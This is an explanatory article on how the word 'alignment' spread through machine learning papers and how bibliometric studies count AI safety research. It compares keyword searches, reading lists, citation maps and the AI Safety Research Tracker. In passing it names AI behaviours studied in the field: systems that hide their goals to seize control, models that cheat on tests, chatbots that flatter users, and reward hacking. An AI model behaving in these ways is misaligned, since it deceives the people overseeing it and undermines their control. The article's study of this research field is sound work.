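# The Growth of "Alignment" as a Keyword in Machine Learning Publications

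## What "alignment" means in machine learning papers

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals or values that people intend. The term also refers to the research field that works on this problem. Since 2022, the word "alignment" has spread through papers, workshops and conference submission tracks in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Counting the papers that contain the word is a risky way to measure the growth of research on AI alignment, because researchers used "alignment" for other things long before anyone applied it to human goals, and those who now apply it to human goals mean at least three different things by it.

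### Older technical senses still in use

Alignment is a relation between two things. To call x aligned with y, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out, is to claim that the two agree or match, so a reader always has to ask what x is and what y is. In the technical senses that predate AI alignment, the answer usually has nothing to do with human intentions:

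- Word alignment, in machine translation, means linking the words of a sentence with their counterparts in a translation. In "the red house" and "la maison rouge", "red" goes with "rouge" although the two words stand in different places.
- Sequence alignment, in biology and speech processing, means lining up two strings of symbols and leaving gaps where one of them lacks an element. GATTACA and GATACA line up once a program leaves a gap for the missing T.
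- Image registration, which many papers call image alignment, means shifting, rotating or warping one picture until it lies on top of another, for example two brain scans of the same patient from different years.
- Image–text alignment means matching pictures with the words that describe them, so that a model pairs a photograph of a dog on a beach with the right caption out of thousands.
- Representational alignment means the similarity between the internal representations of two systems, that is, the lists of numbers into which each system turns its inputs. Two image classifiers are aligned in this sense if both place cats nearer to dogs than to trucks.

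Researchers at IBM published a series of word alignment models between 1988 and 1993, and most statistical translation systems relied on them for almost twenty years, until neural networks took over. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) opens its chapter on alignment by explaining that the term typically meant linking the words of a sentence in one language with those in another, such as Chinese and English. It now also covers matching the outputs of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, with human expectations.

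Papers still use "alignment" in its older senses, and these papers turn up in keyword searches. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reports many false positives from searching abstracts for "alignment" and related keywords. The old and new senses also overlap. Jha and colleagues list work on getting a vision model to describe images accurately as a case of AI alignment in its loosest sense, where a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Some image–text papers count as alignment research under that definition but not under a stricter one, so two careful people could reasonably sort the same abstracts differently.

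### A problem, a training step and a property

Among papers that concern human goals, the oldest use of "alignment" is as a name for the problem itself. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes what a model learns, defines it as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants, and places it within the broader field of AI safety. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues, refers to behavior in line with human intentions and values, and adds that alignment concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) leaves values out of its definition and locates the problem in the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use for training. For instance, a model that learns to optimize code may write a program that passes every test it is given but fails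 on an untested input.

These definitions leave much unspecified. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a word that different groups can unite around because it has no fixed meaning. They found that some authors wanted to align AI with human standards, wants, motives, preferences, intents, expectations or goals, while others used the word to mean avoiding harm or a far-future catastrophe.

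Jha and colleagues sort the meanings of "alignment" into three ideals. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does its task as its developers intend. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society. A recommender system that maximizes clicks as designed but polarizes its audience meets the first ideal and fails the second. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals against human interests and hide those goals until nobody can interfere. Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict. Reducing a chatbot's tendency to make up facts improves its reliability and perhaps its judiciousness, but a researcher worried about takeover may object to making systems more competent without specific countermeasures against takeover. If the ideals do conflict, a count of all research labeled "AI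 alignment" can include projects that work against each other.

Alignment is also a stage in building a chatbot. Developers first pre-train an LLM to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but often doesn't follow instructions. Xiao and Zhu note that such a model, given an article and a request for a summary, is likely to continue the article. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that people prefer. Xiao and Zhu call everything after pre-training the alignment stage, and they count even writing good prompts as a form of alignment that needs no training. Ji and colleagues instead divide the field into two halves. "Forward alignment" is training a system to be aligned. "Backward alignment" is gathering evidence about whether a system is in fact aligned and governing its use, and it includes safety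 evaluations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

Finally, researchers treat alignment as a property that a finished model has to some degree, always relative to somebody. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions. They said explicitly that they had aligned it with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

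All three uses occur in that paper. Ouyang and colleagues write about alignment problems that arise only with superhuman systems, the cost of their "alignment procedure", and models that "retain some alignment" on tasks they had little direct training for. Readers in the field switch between these uses without noticing.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization

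Much of the training called alignment is preference tuning, which means training a model on human or AI judgments about which of its outputs are better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference tuning famous. Ouyang and colleagues carried out RLHF in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. Researchers usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that A wins about 88% of the time. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning,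 a kind of trial-and-error training, to adjust the language model so that its answers earned high scores. The standard objective in this step is the average score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the model produced by the first step. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the language model can drift toward text that scores well but reads badly.

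Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the same objective, score minus penalty, and its known solution: the best model gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, because the comparison uses only the difference between their rewards. The result is an ordinary classification loss, −log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]), where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model,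 and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. In experiments on controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as existing methods. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler implementation and more stable training.

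### From a safety idea to a standard production step

RLHF is older than chatbots, and part of the motive for it was long-term safety. Jha and colleagues trace the earliest uses of "alignment" in the AI sense to work from 2014 onward on the risks of highly advanced future systems, and the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind observed that a hand-written reward often produces behavior that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote it. They linked this difficulty to concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. Instead of writing a reward by hand, they showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game player and asked which clip was better. A reward learned from about an hour of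 this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula.

OpenAI's researchers moved the method to language models, at first for tasks such as summarizing text. In January 2022 the company made the InstructGPT models the default on its commercial interface. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the change, describes it as the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research, then several years old, to its product. The commercial case was strong, because contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team, called RLHF a building block for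 aligning superhuman systems but conceded that their work did not involve the problems specific to such systems. How much preference tuning contributes to long-term safety is still disputed.

The name "alignment" stuck to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, attributes the technique's fame to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. Through early 2023, RLHF took up much of the interest in post-training, which covers everything developers do to a language model after pre-training. In October 2023, Kirk and colleagues wrote that "alignment" had attracted unprecedented attention in the past year from researchers, companies, policymakers and the public.

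RLHF is now one of several components of post-training. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. He speaks of aligning a model mainly in connection with preferences. DPO and related methods are collectively called "direct alignment algorithms", so a paper that makes one of them run faster can be an alignment paper by vocabulary alone, regardless of its author's views on the goals of future AI systems.

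### What a count measures

A keyword count is the number of papers whose title, abstract or keyword field contains a given word. Suppose a conference publishes 400 papers in a year and ten of the abstracts contain "alignment". The ten papers in this table are invented.

| | Subject of the abstract | Sense of "alignment" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linking words in English and Swahili sentences | Word alignment |
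| 2 | A faster way to compare protein sequences | Sequence alignment |
| 3 | Overlaying satellite photographs from two seasons | Image registration |
| 4 | Pairing photographs with captions | Image–text alignment |
| 5 | Comparing the inner workings of two vision networks | Representational alignment |
| 6 | A version of DPO that needs less memory | Training step |
| 7 | A better reward model for a medical chatbot | Training step |
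| 8 | Measuring how well a chatbot's answers match its users' values | Property of a model |
| 9 | Supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check | Problem |
| 10 | Detecting whether a model hides its goals | Problem |

The keyword search returns 10 abstracts, and its precision is the fraction of those papers that are on the intended topic. If the topic is AI alignment in any of its three uses, abstracts 6 to 10 qualify and precision is 50%. For someone interested only in research on the alignment problem itself, only abstracts 9 and 10 qualify, and precision is 20%. A precision figure therefore means little without knowing which topic the person checking the papers had in mind.

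Recall is the fraction of the papers on the intended topic that a search returns. It is harder to establish because it depends on papers the search missed. Suppose three more of the 400 papers are about AI alignment in the broad sense but never use the word in their abstracts, such as one on chatbots that flatter their users and another on models that cheat on tests. The search has then returned five of the eight papers on the topic, so recall is 5/8, or 62.5%.

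A search for "alignment" in titles and abstracts misses the three papers that did most to define preference tuning: Christiano and colleagues (2017), Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT), and Rafailov and colleagues (DPO). The InstructGPT abstract contains "aligned" and "aligning", and the DPO abstract contains "align", so a search for every form of the word would find these two but also return more irrelevant papers. It would still miss the 2017 paper, which mentions misalignment only in its introduction.

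A topic's share is the number of papers on it divided by the number of all papers in the same venues and year. In the example, the share is 8/400, or 2%, whereas the uncorrected keyword count would give 10/400, or 2.5%. Dividing by the total corrects for the growth of the field. If the conference doubled to 800 papers and published 16 on AI alignment, the number of AI alignment papers would double but their share would stay at 2%.

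Low precision inflates a keyword count and low recall deflates it, so the two errors partly cancel. The true number of papers is the count times precision divided by recall, which here is 10 × 0.5 / 0.625 = 8. A keyword count can misstate the size of a literature and still give the correct growth rate if precision and recall stay the same from year to year, but there is no reason to expect that when the use of a word is changing. Suppose the conference stays at 400 papers the next year and ten more abstracts contain "alignment", all of them about preference tuning. The keyword count goes from 10 to 20, but the number of matching papers on the problem of AI alignment is still two, so the precision of the search for that topic drops from 20% to 10%.

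## How much alignment research was counted before 2022

According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the share of safety papers at three large machine learning conferences rose more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. A multiple that large depends heavily on the starting figure, and researchers who measured the field before 2022 arrived at very different figures. One group based its count on about 700 papers and another on more than 15,000, mostly because they collected papers differently.

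### Starting from a reading list

*Understanding AI alignment research*, by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), tried to count the work that alignment researchers themselves saw as part of their field. They also collected books, blogs, wikis and interview transcripts, but they analyzed only arXiv and the Alignment Forum. ArXiv is a public server where scientists post papers, often before peer review. The Alignment Forum is a curated website, opened in 2018, where alignment researchers post shorter pieces.

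In March 2022, Kirchner and colleagues downloaded every post on the forum and removed event announcements, which left 2,138 articles. Collecting papers from arXiv was harder because it has no section for alignment, so they needed a seed list of papers that somebody had already judged to be on the topic. They started with a bibliography from 2020, added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading, and removed whatever was not about alignment, which left 707 papers.

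The bibliography came from *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel included papers motivated by concern about the safety of such AI, even if the papers didn't mention it, and excluded papers that somebody would probably have written without that concern. This rule avoids the false matches and omissions of a keyword search.

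The drawback is that somebody has to judge motives. Riedel and Deibel found many of the papers in their database by asking organizations with a declared focus on safety. As a result, one researcher pointed out, the database included a paper Dan Hendrycks wrote with co-authors at DeepMind but omitted one he published without them in the same year, which had four times as many citations. Riedel and Deibel agreed that they had no easy way to track researchers outside those organizations.

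Outsiders also struggled to apply the rule. For *RAFT*, a set of text classification tests, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers written instructions and 50 labeled examples from the database, then asked them to label 100 more items as safety research or not. The workers voted in groups of five and scored 0.609 on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-3 scored 0.656, and giving every item the same label would have scored 0.344. Crowd workers scored 0.917 on a legal task, spotting sentences that overturn an earlier ruling. Specialists would presumably agree with the database more often, but Alex and colleagues did not test any.

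Kirchner and colleagues counted forum posts and arXiv papers together and found that output had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to over 400 by the time of their study, at least a twentyfold rise in five years. Part of that rise reflects a new place to publish short pieces, since three quarters of the 2,845 articles are forum posts and the forum did not exist in 2017. A typical post also contains less research than a typical paper, as Riedel and Deibel noted about blog posts. The 400 articles are therefore not directly comparable with a later count of conference papers.

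### What the early field looked like

To see what the articles were about, Kirchner and colleagues ran each title and abstract through SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers, which turned the text into a list of 768 numbers. Similar texts get similar numbers. They used the first few paragraphs of forum posts that had no abstract. They then grouped the articles with k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of center points among the articles, assigns each article to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its articles, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They chose five groups and named them afterwards based on who wrote the articles and what words recurred.

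| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Most prolific author (articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | Stuart Armstrong (54) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as large language models | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
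| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | Sergey Levine (55) |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |

These cluster sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 articles in the corpus, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the proportions are only rough. They also concede that the number of clusters is partly subjective. Still, most of this research was quite unlike the preference tuning that later made "alignment" a common word. The largest cluster, theory, appeared mostly on the forum, as did the work on values and governance. The cluster that included language models held less than a fifth of the articles.

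Most authors had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60 each. In the foundations cluster, the five most prolific authors wrote up to 444 of the 988 articles (fewer if they wrote some together), compared with at most 75 of 593 in the tool cluster. In a field like this, one or two people posting more or less often can change the yearly total substantially.

### A decline produced by the list

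Kirchner and colleagues' count of arXiv papers fell steeply after 2019, while their count of forum posts kept rising. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, since their main source dated from 2020 and they had extended it by hand.

Riedel and Deibel had already found a similar drop. In their database, technical papers from safety organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. The count fell less, from 92 to 82, when papers from everyone else were included, and rose from 125 to 161 when blog posts and other web content were added. Riedel and Deibel concluded that they could not explain the drop. They considered the pandemic, a shift toward blog posts, and delays in recording papers. An organization can't report a paper until its author has told it about the paper, and a review article can't cite work that came out after it. But such delays should also have reduced the number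 of governance papers, which did not fall.

Kirchner and colleagues looked for the missing papers with a classifier. They first collected the 1,679 arXiv papers that the 707 seed papers cited and that were not on the seed list. Alignment research mostly cites ordinary AI research, so these papers served as examples of non-alignment research. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of both sets and tested it on the remaining 20%. This simple statistical model takes SPECTER's 768 numbers for a paper and returns a score between 0 and 100%. Then they scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those above 75%, a cutoff they chose after looking at the scores of forum posts and reading some of the papers.

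This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as were on the original list. With them included, the decline disappeared and the arXiv curve rose as fast as the forum's.

The result makes it very likely that the collection method caused the fall, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the literature grew. On the test papers, the classifier had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it scored a random seed paper above a random cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also reliably rejected quantum physics papers, but that is an easy test. The training data included, as negative examples, any alignment papers that seed papers cited but the seed list had missed.

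Kirchner and colleagues don't report precision for the 4,621 papers, meaning the share that are about alignment. Precision matters a great deal when most of the papers searched are on other topics. Suppose, with invented figures, that arXiv's AI section receives 10,000 papers in a year, of which 200 are about alignment, and that the classifier keeps half of those and 3% of the rest. It returns 100 alignment papers and 294 others, a precision of about 25%. If the section then doubles to 20,000 papers but still has only 200 about alignment, the classifier returns 694 papers, an increase of 76%.

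A fixed seed list causes the opposite error. It is most complete for the years before its compilers stopped looking, so counts based on it tend to be too low for the most recent years. Using those years as a baseline then exaggerates later growth. If the list contains only 50 of 100 papers from 2021, and a thorough search finds 400 from 2023, the literature seems to have grown eightfold when it grew fourfold.

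### Searching databases for phrases

Two years earlier, Juric, Sandic and Brcic had counted papers by keyword for *AI safety* (2020). They wrote a query for each of about a dozen topics, from interpretability to reward hacking, and adjusted it in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, until its precision, estimated from a sample of results, reached about 90%. They then ran the queries in two other databases, Web of Science and Google Scholar, for the years 1985 to 2019.

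A publication search found a marked increase in research since 2015, driven mainly by interpretability. Value alignment was a small topic that had suddenly begun to grow. Because the search uses the same query for every year, anyone can repeat it, and it does not become outdated the way a reading list does.

Juric and colleagues controlled precision but did not measure recall, and some of their queries were narrow. For value alignment, a paper had to contain "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and also "artificial" and "ethics". The extra words presumably exclude biology papers on sequence alignment, but they also exclude technical papers on learning rewards from human judgments if they never mention ethics. Juric and colleagues left out topics for which no query gave clean results, such as verification (proving that a system meets a specification), so their graphs don't measure how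 much research there was on those topics.

Searching for a fixed phrase can also make a field seem to begin when its name came into use. Juric and colleagues report almost no work on AI policy before 2018, but they searched only for "AI policy" or "AI governance". Their search would miss a 2012 legal article on liability for autonomous machines that used neither phrase.

Juric and colleagues acknowledged that much of the interesting work appeared only as preprints or blog posts, and that some organizations had stopped publishing. They also warned that the growing number of journals and conferences could inflate their trends. Their results lean toward conventional applied research, very little of which would have qualified for Riedel and Deibel's database. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the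 most common keywords.

In a later review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases in November 2023 for AI terms together with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. After screening they kept 383, or 14%. Some of the rejected papers did concern safety, but each only in one narrow application. They too found growth, from 2016 onward. But they left out most preprints, as well as forums, whose posts make up most of Kirchner and colleagues' corpus.

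### Following citations

The third method uses neither a list of papers nor a direct count of keywords. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, maintains a map of the world's scientific literature. As CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* explains, the map groups publications into clusters whose members cite one another more than they cite papers in other clusters. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched it for robustness (making systems hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of receiving a fixed one. They worked in four steps:

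1. They drew up keywords for each area, such as "adversarial example" and "human feedback", leaving out terms that were too broad.
2. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped those that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction. This left 13.
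4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which less than 40% of the papers were relevant. This left eight.

The eight clusters held 15,197 papers: 6,154 in the robustness clusters, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning. Keywords were used only to identify the clusters, so a relevant paper with unusual vocabulary could still count if it cited related work. All three areas grew in the second half of the 2010s. Robustness grew most abruptly, from almost nothing before 2014, and most of that research concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

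Reward learning is the area nearest to what "alignment" later came to mean, and it was the hardest to measure. All three of its clusters were in research on robots and the people who work with them. Toner and Acharya judged that much of this work had goals such as making robots more responsive to their users, with no particular concern for safety. For two of the clusters, their estimates of how much was relevant differ between the main text and the appendix, so the number of relevant papers ranges from about 2,500 to 2,900. When the report came out in February 2022, a month after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model, research on training language models with human feedback did not yet form a cluster that the search could find.

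A method that keeps or rejects whole clusters also misses papers scattered among other subjects. Toner and Acharya expected some reward learning papers to be in a general reinforcement learning cluster, where they would not be counted. The total also excluded the cluster with the most explicit discussion of risks from advanced AI, because too few of its papers counted as AI research for it to pass the second step. That cluster had 1,268 papers, about 41% of them relevant, and included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into technical research problems.

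Toner and Acharya compared their 15,197 papers with the more than 1.9 million in all clusters that were mostly about AI, and concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. ETO, a CSET project, later put the share at 2% in *The state of global AI research*. The earlier figure is hard to extend to later years because CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya's report appeared, and the original eight clusters no longer exist. They could only list the new clusters that most resemble the old ones.

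## How fast the literature grew after 2022

The 25-fold rise in the share of safety papers comes from the AI Safety Research Tracker, the dataset behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. The Tracker uses the same procedure for papers published before and after the release of ChatGPT.

### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The Tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onward for the main programs of three large machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It includes every paper, without selecting by keyword or from a reading list. A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and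 fairness, or general capabilities. In a second pass, it assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper. The Tracker's developers published the prompts, the code and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can check the labels.

The topic is AI safety, which is broader than AI alignment in some ways and narrower in others. It has 17 subdomains, only one of which covers training models to behave as intended, but it would normally exclude a paper on chatbots that invent facts.

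| Conference year | Safety papers | Share of all papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The 25-fold rise is measured from 2019, when the classifier accepted nine papers. Three more papers that year would make the rise 19-fold, and three fewer would make it about 38-fold. Growth measured from 2022 is less sensitive to such small changes. The share rose 6.3-fold from 2022 to 2025, and adding or removing three papers in 2022 would only move that figure to 6.0 or 6.7.

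The developers revised the prompt until the labels suited their criteria, but they give no error rate. Errors at a constant rate would probably make the growth look too small. If the classifier wrongly labeled one in 500 papers on other topics as safety papers, about 10 of the 48 papers in 2022 would be errors but only 23 of the 744 in 2025, and the true increase would be 19-fold instead of 15.5-fold. Errors that became more common over time, for instance because more abstracts mention safety in passing, would make the growth look too large.

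### Separating the topic from the field

Growth in the number of safety papers splits into two factors:

growth in safety papers = growth in all papers × growth in share

From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers accepted at the three conferences grew from 48 to 744, a factor of 15.5. This is the product of a 2.45-fold increase in all accepted papers, from 4,998 to 12,249, and a 6.3-fold increase in the share that were safety papers. Growth in accepted papers alone would have produced about 118 safety papers in 2025, and growth in the share alone about 304.

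The share is the better measure of changed priorities, since conferences grow for reasons unrelated to safety. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) attributes the surge in submissions to general enthusiasm for AI, funding that depends on frequent publication, and language models that make papers easier to write. The growth isn't limited to the Tracker's three conferences. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts accepted papers at those three plus the main conferences on computational linguistics (ACL) and computer vision (CVPR). The total rose from 8,733 in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, a factor of 2.3.

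Raw counts are about to become even less informative. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), the number of papers reviewed for ICLR grew by 43% in 2023, by 44% in 2024 and by about 65% in each of the next two years. For the 2027 conference it rose by 115%, from 18,791 to 40,458. If ICLR's acceptance rate and safety's share of papers stay the same, the number of safety papers there will more than double in a year without any change in what researchers work on.

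Measuring how much safety research exists requires a count rather than a share, because in a growing field the amount of research increases even if its share stays constant. We also can't tell from a rising share whether established researchers changed topics or newcomers arrived with different interests.

A rising share could also mean that reviewers had come to favor safety papers, since the Tracker includes only accepted papers. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) provides some evidence against this. It mapped the abstracts of 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, including rejected ones, and found no systematic differences in acceptance between subfields. But it had no separate category for safety, so it could have missed a preference for such a small topic.

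### Why 2026 is not yet a full year

The Tracker's 2026 figures include ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, which comes last in the calendar. The 34% rise in safety papers from 2025 to 2026, from 744 to 999, therefore doesn't show that growth slowed after the count doubled from 2024 to 2025.

The slowdown disappears when the comparison covers the same conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban report that ICLR accepted 3,703 papers in 2025, ICML 3,402 and NeurIPS 5,286, so NeurIPS, the missing conference, supplied over two fifths of that year's papers. The Tracker's developers found similar safety shares at all three, so the 2025 share of 6.1% can be applied to ICLR and ICML alone. That gives roughly 430 safety papers, and 999 is 2.3 times that.

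The denominator for 2026 is also incomplete. The 11,979 accepted papers come from only two conferences, including 5,355 from ICLR, according to ICLR (2026). This makes the field seem to have stopped growing, although the same two conferences accepted only about 7,100 papers the year before. The 2026 share of 8.3% is less distorted than the counts, since leaving out NeurIPS shrinks both the numerator and the denominator, but it is still provisional. Growth rates in numbers of papers should stop at 2025 until the NeurIPS papers are included.

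### The jump between 2023 and 2024

The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, a factor of 3.7. The conferences grew by a factor of 1.35, so safety papers' share of conference papers grew by a factor of 2.7. This was by far the share's fastest growth in any year after 2022, compared with factors of 1.6 in 2023 and 1.5 in 2025. The number of safety papers increased by more in 2025 (374, compared with 269 in 2024), but by then both the field and the topic were larger.

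Preprints show a similar pattern. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events, funding and papers that runs to mid-2026, includes a yearly search of arXiv titles and abstracts. A combined query for safety phrases, counting each paper once, returned 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. A separate query for RLHF, reward models, DPO and preference optimization returned 25, 43, 275, 1,010 and 1,777 papers in the same years.

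For comparison, *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) counts 2,027 papers related to large language models at 77 computer science conferences in 2022, 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. The table below shows the factor by which each series grew each year.

| Series | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in the Tracker | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Safety papers in the Tracker | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
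| Safety phrases on arXiv | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| RLHF, reward models and DPO on arXiv | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| LLM papers at 77 conferences | 1.9 | 1.8 | no figure |

Both safety series grew fastest in 2024. The RLHF series grew fastest in 2023, although from only 43 papers. Publishing delays probably explain part of that one-year lead, because a preprint can go online the day its authors finish it, whereas ICLR closes submissions in the September before the conference year.

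*A Genealogy of AI Safety* warns that the arXiv queries for individual topics became wider with each revision, which inflated their results, and recommends the combined series for judging the field as a whole. The RLHF query also includes the name of DPO, a method that did not exist before 2023, so some of the growth in its results comes from the choice of search terms. Neither series is adjusted for the growth of arXiv.

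### What could have caused it

At least four explanations fit a rise that began in 2023 and was steepest in 2024.

- Instruction-tuned chatbots. ChatGPT gave researchers a widely used product whose behavior depended on preference tuning, and a supply of failures to study.
- Open-weight models. Once companies published the trained parameters of capable language models, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, university groups could retrain and inspect such models themselves.
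- Cheaper methods. DPO put preference tuning within reach of smaller budgets.
- Public concern. Governments, companies and newspapers began to discuss the dangers of AI, which may have drawn researchers and money to the subject.

The first explanation has the best support, though most of that support comes from timing. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* notes that submissions for ICLR 2023 closed in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out. Khanbayov and Kurban count 1,573 accepted papers at that conference, so nearly a quarter of the Tracker's papers for 2023 can't have been a response to ChatGPT. The 2024 conferences were the first for which every author had seen ChatGPT before submitting, and the share jumped that year.

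Safety research also grew alongside research on language models in general. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. They call such a surge a topical phase transition, in which a topic stays marginal for years and then spreads across several conferences within one to three years. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, grew steadily over the same period. Khanbayov and Kurban did not examine safety, but its share in the Tracker rose in much the same way, from 1% or less through 2022 to 6% in 2025.

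The growth in language-model papers may explain some or most of the growth in safety papers. Khanbayov and Kurban's figures imply that language-model papers grew at least 11-fold between 2022 and 2025, not far short of the 15.5-fold growth in safety papers. On those numbers, most of the growth in safety papers could have occurred even if the fraction of language-model papers about safety stayed roughly constant. In the count from 77 conferences, LLM papers grew 3.5-fold from 2022 to 2024. Had safety papers grown at the same rate, the Tracker would have found about 170 in 2024, but it found 370. The two comparisons cover different conferences and define a language-model paper differently, so the part of the growth specific to safety could be small or more than half. Khanbayov and Kurban decline to attribute the growth of the conferences to any cause.

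Methods that need less compute, such as DPO, can't directly account for most of the increase. Papers on alignment training make up about a fifth of the Tracker's safety papers, and DPO doesn't obviously help with research on other topics, such as interpretability. DPO also came too late to start the rise in preference tuning, since it was introduced in May 2023 and the number of RLHF preprints was already growing fast that year. Lambert mentions open-source RLHF tools that predate ChatGPT, so researchers already had other ways to do preference tuning. DPO may well have helped sustain the growth in 2024 and 2025, but yearly totals can't show that.

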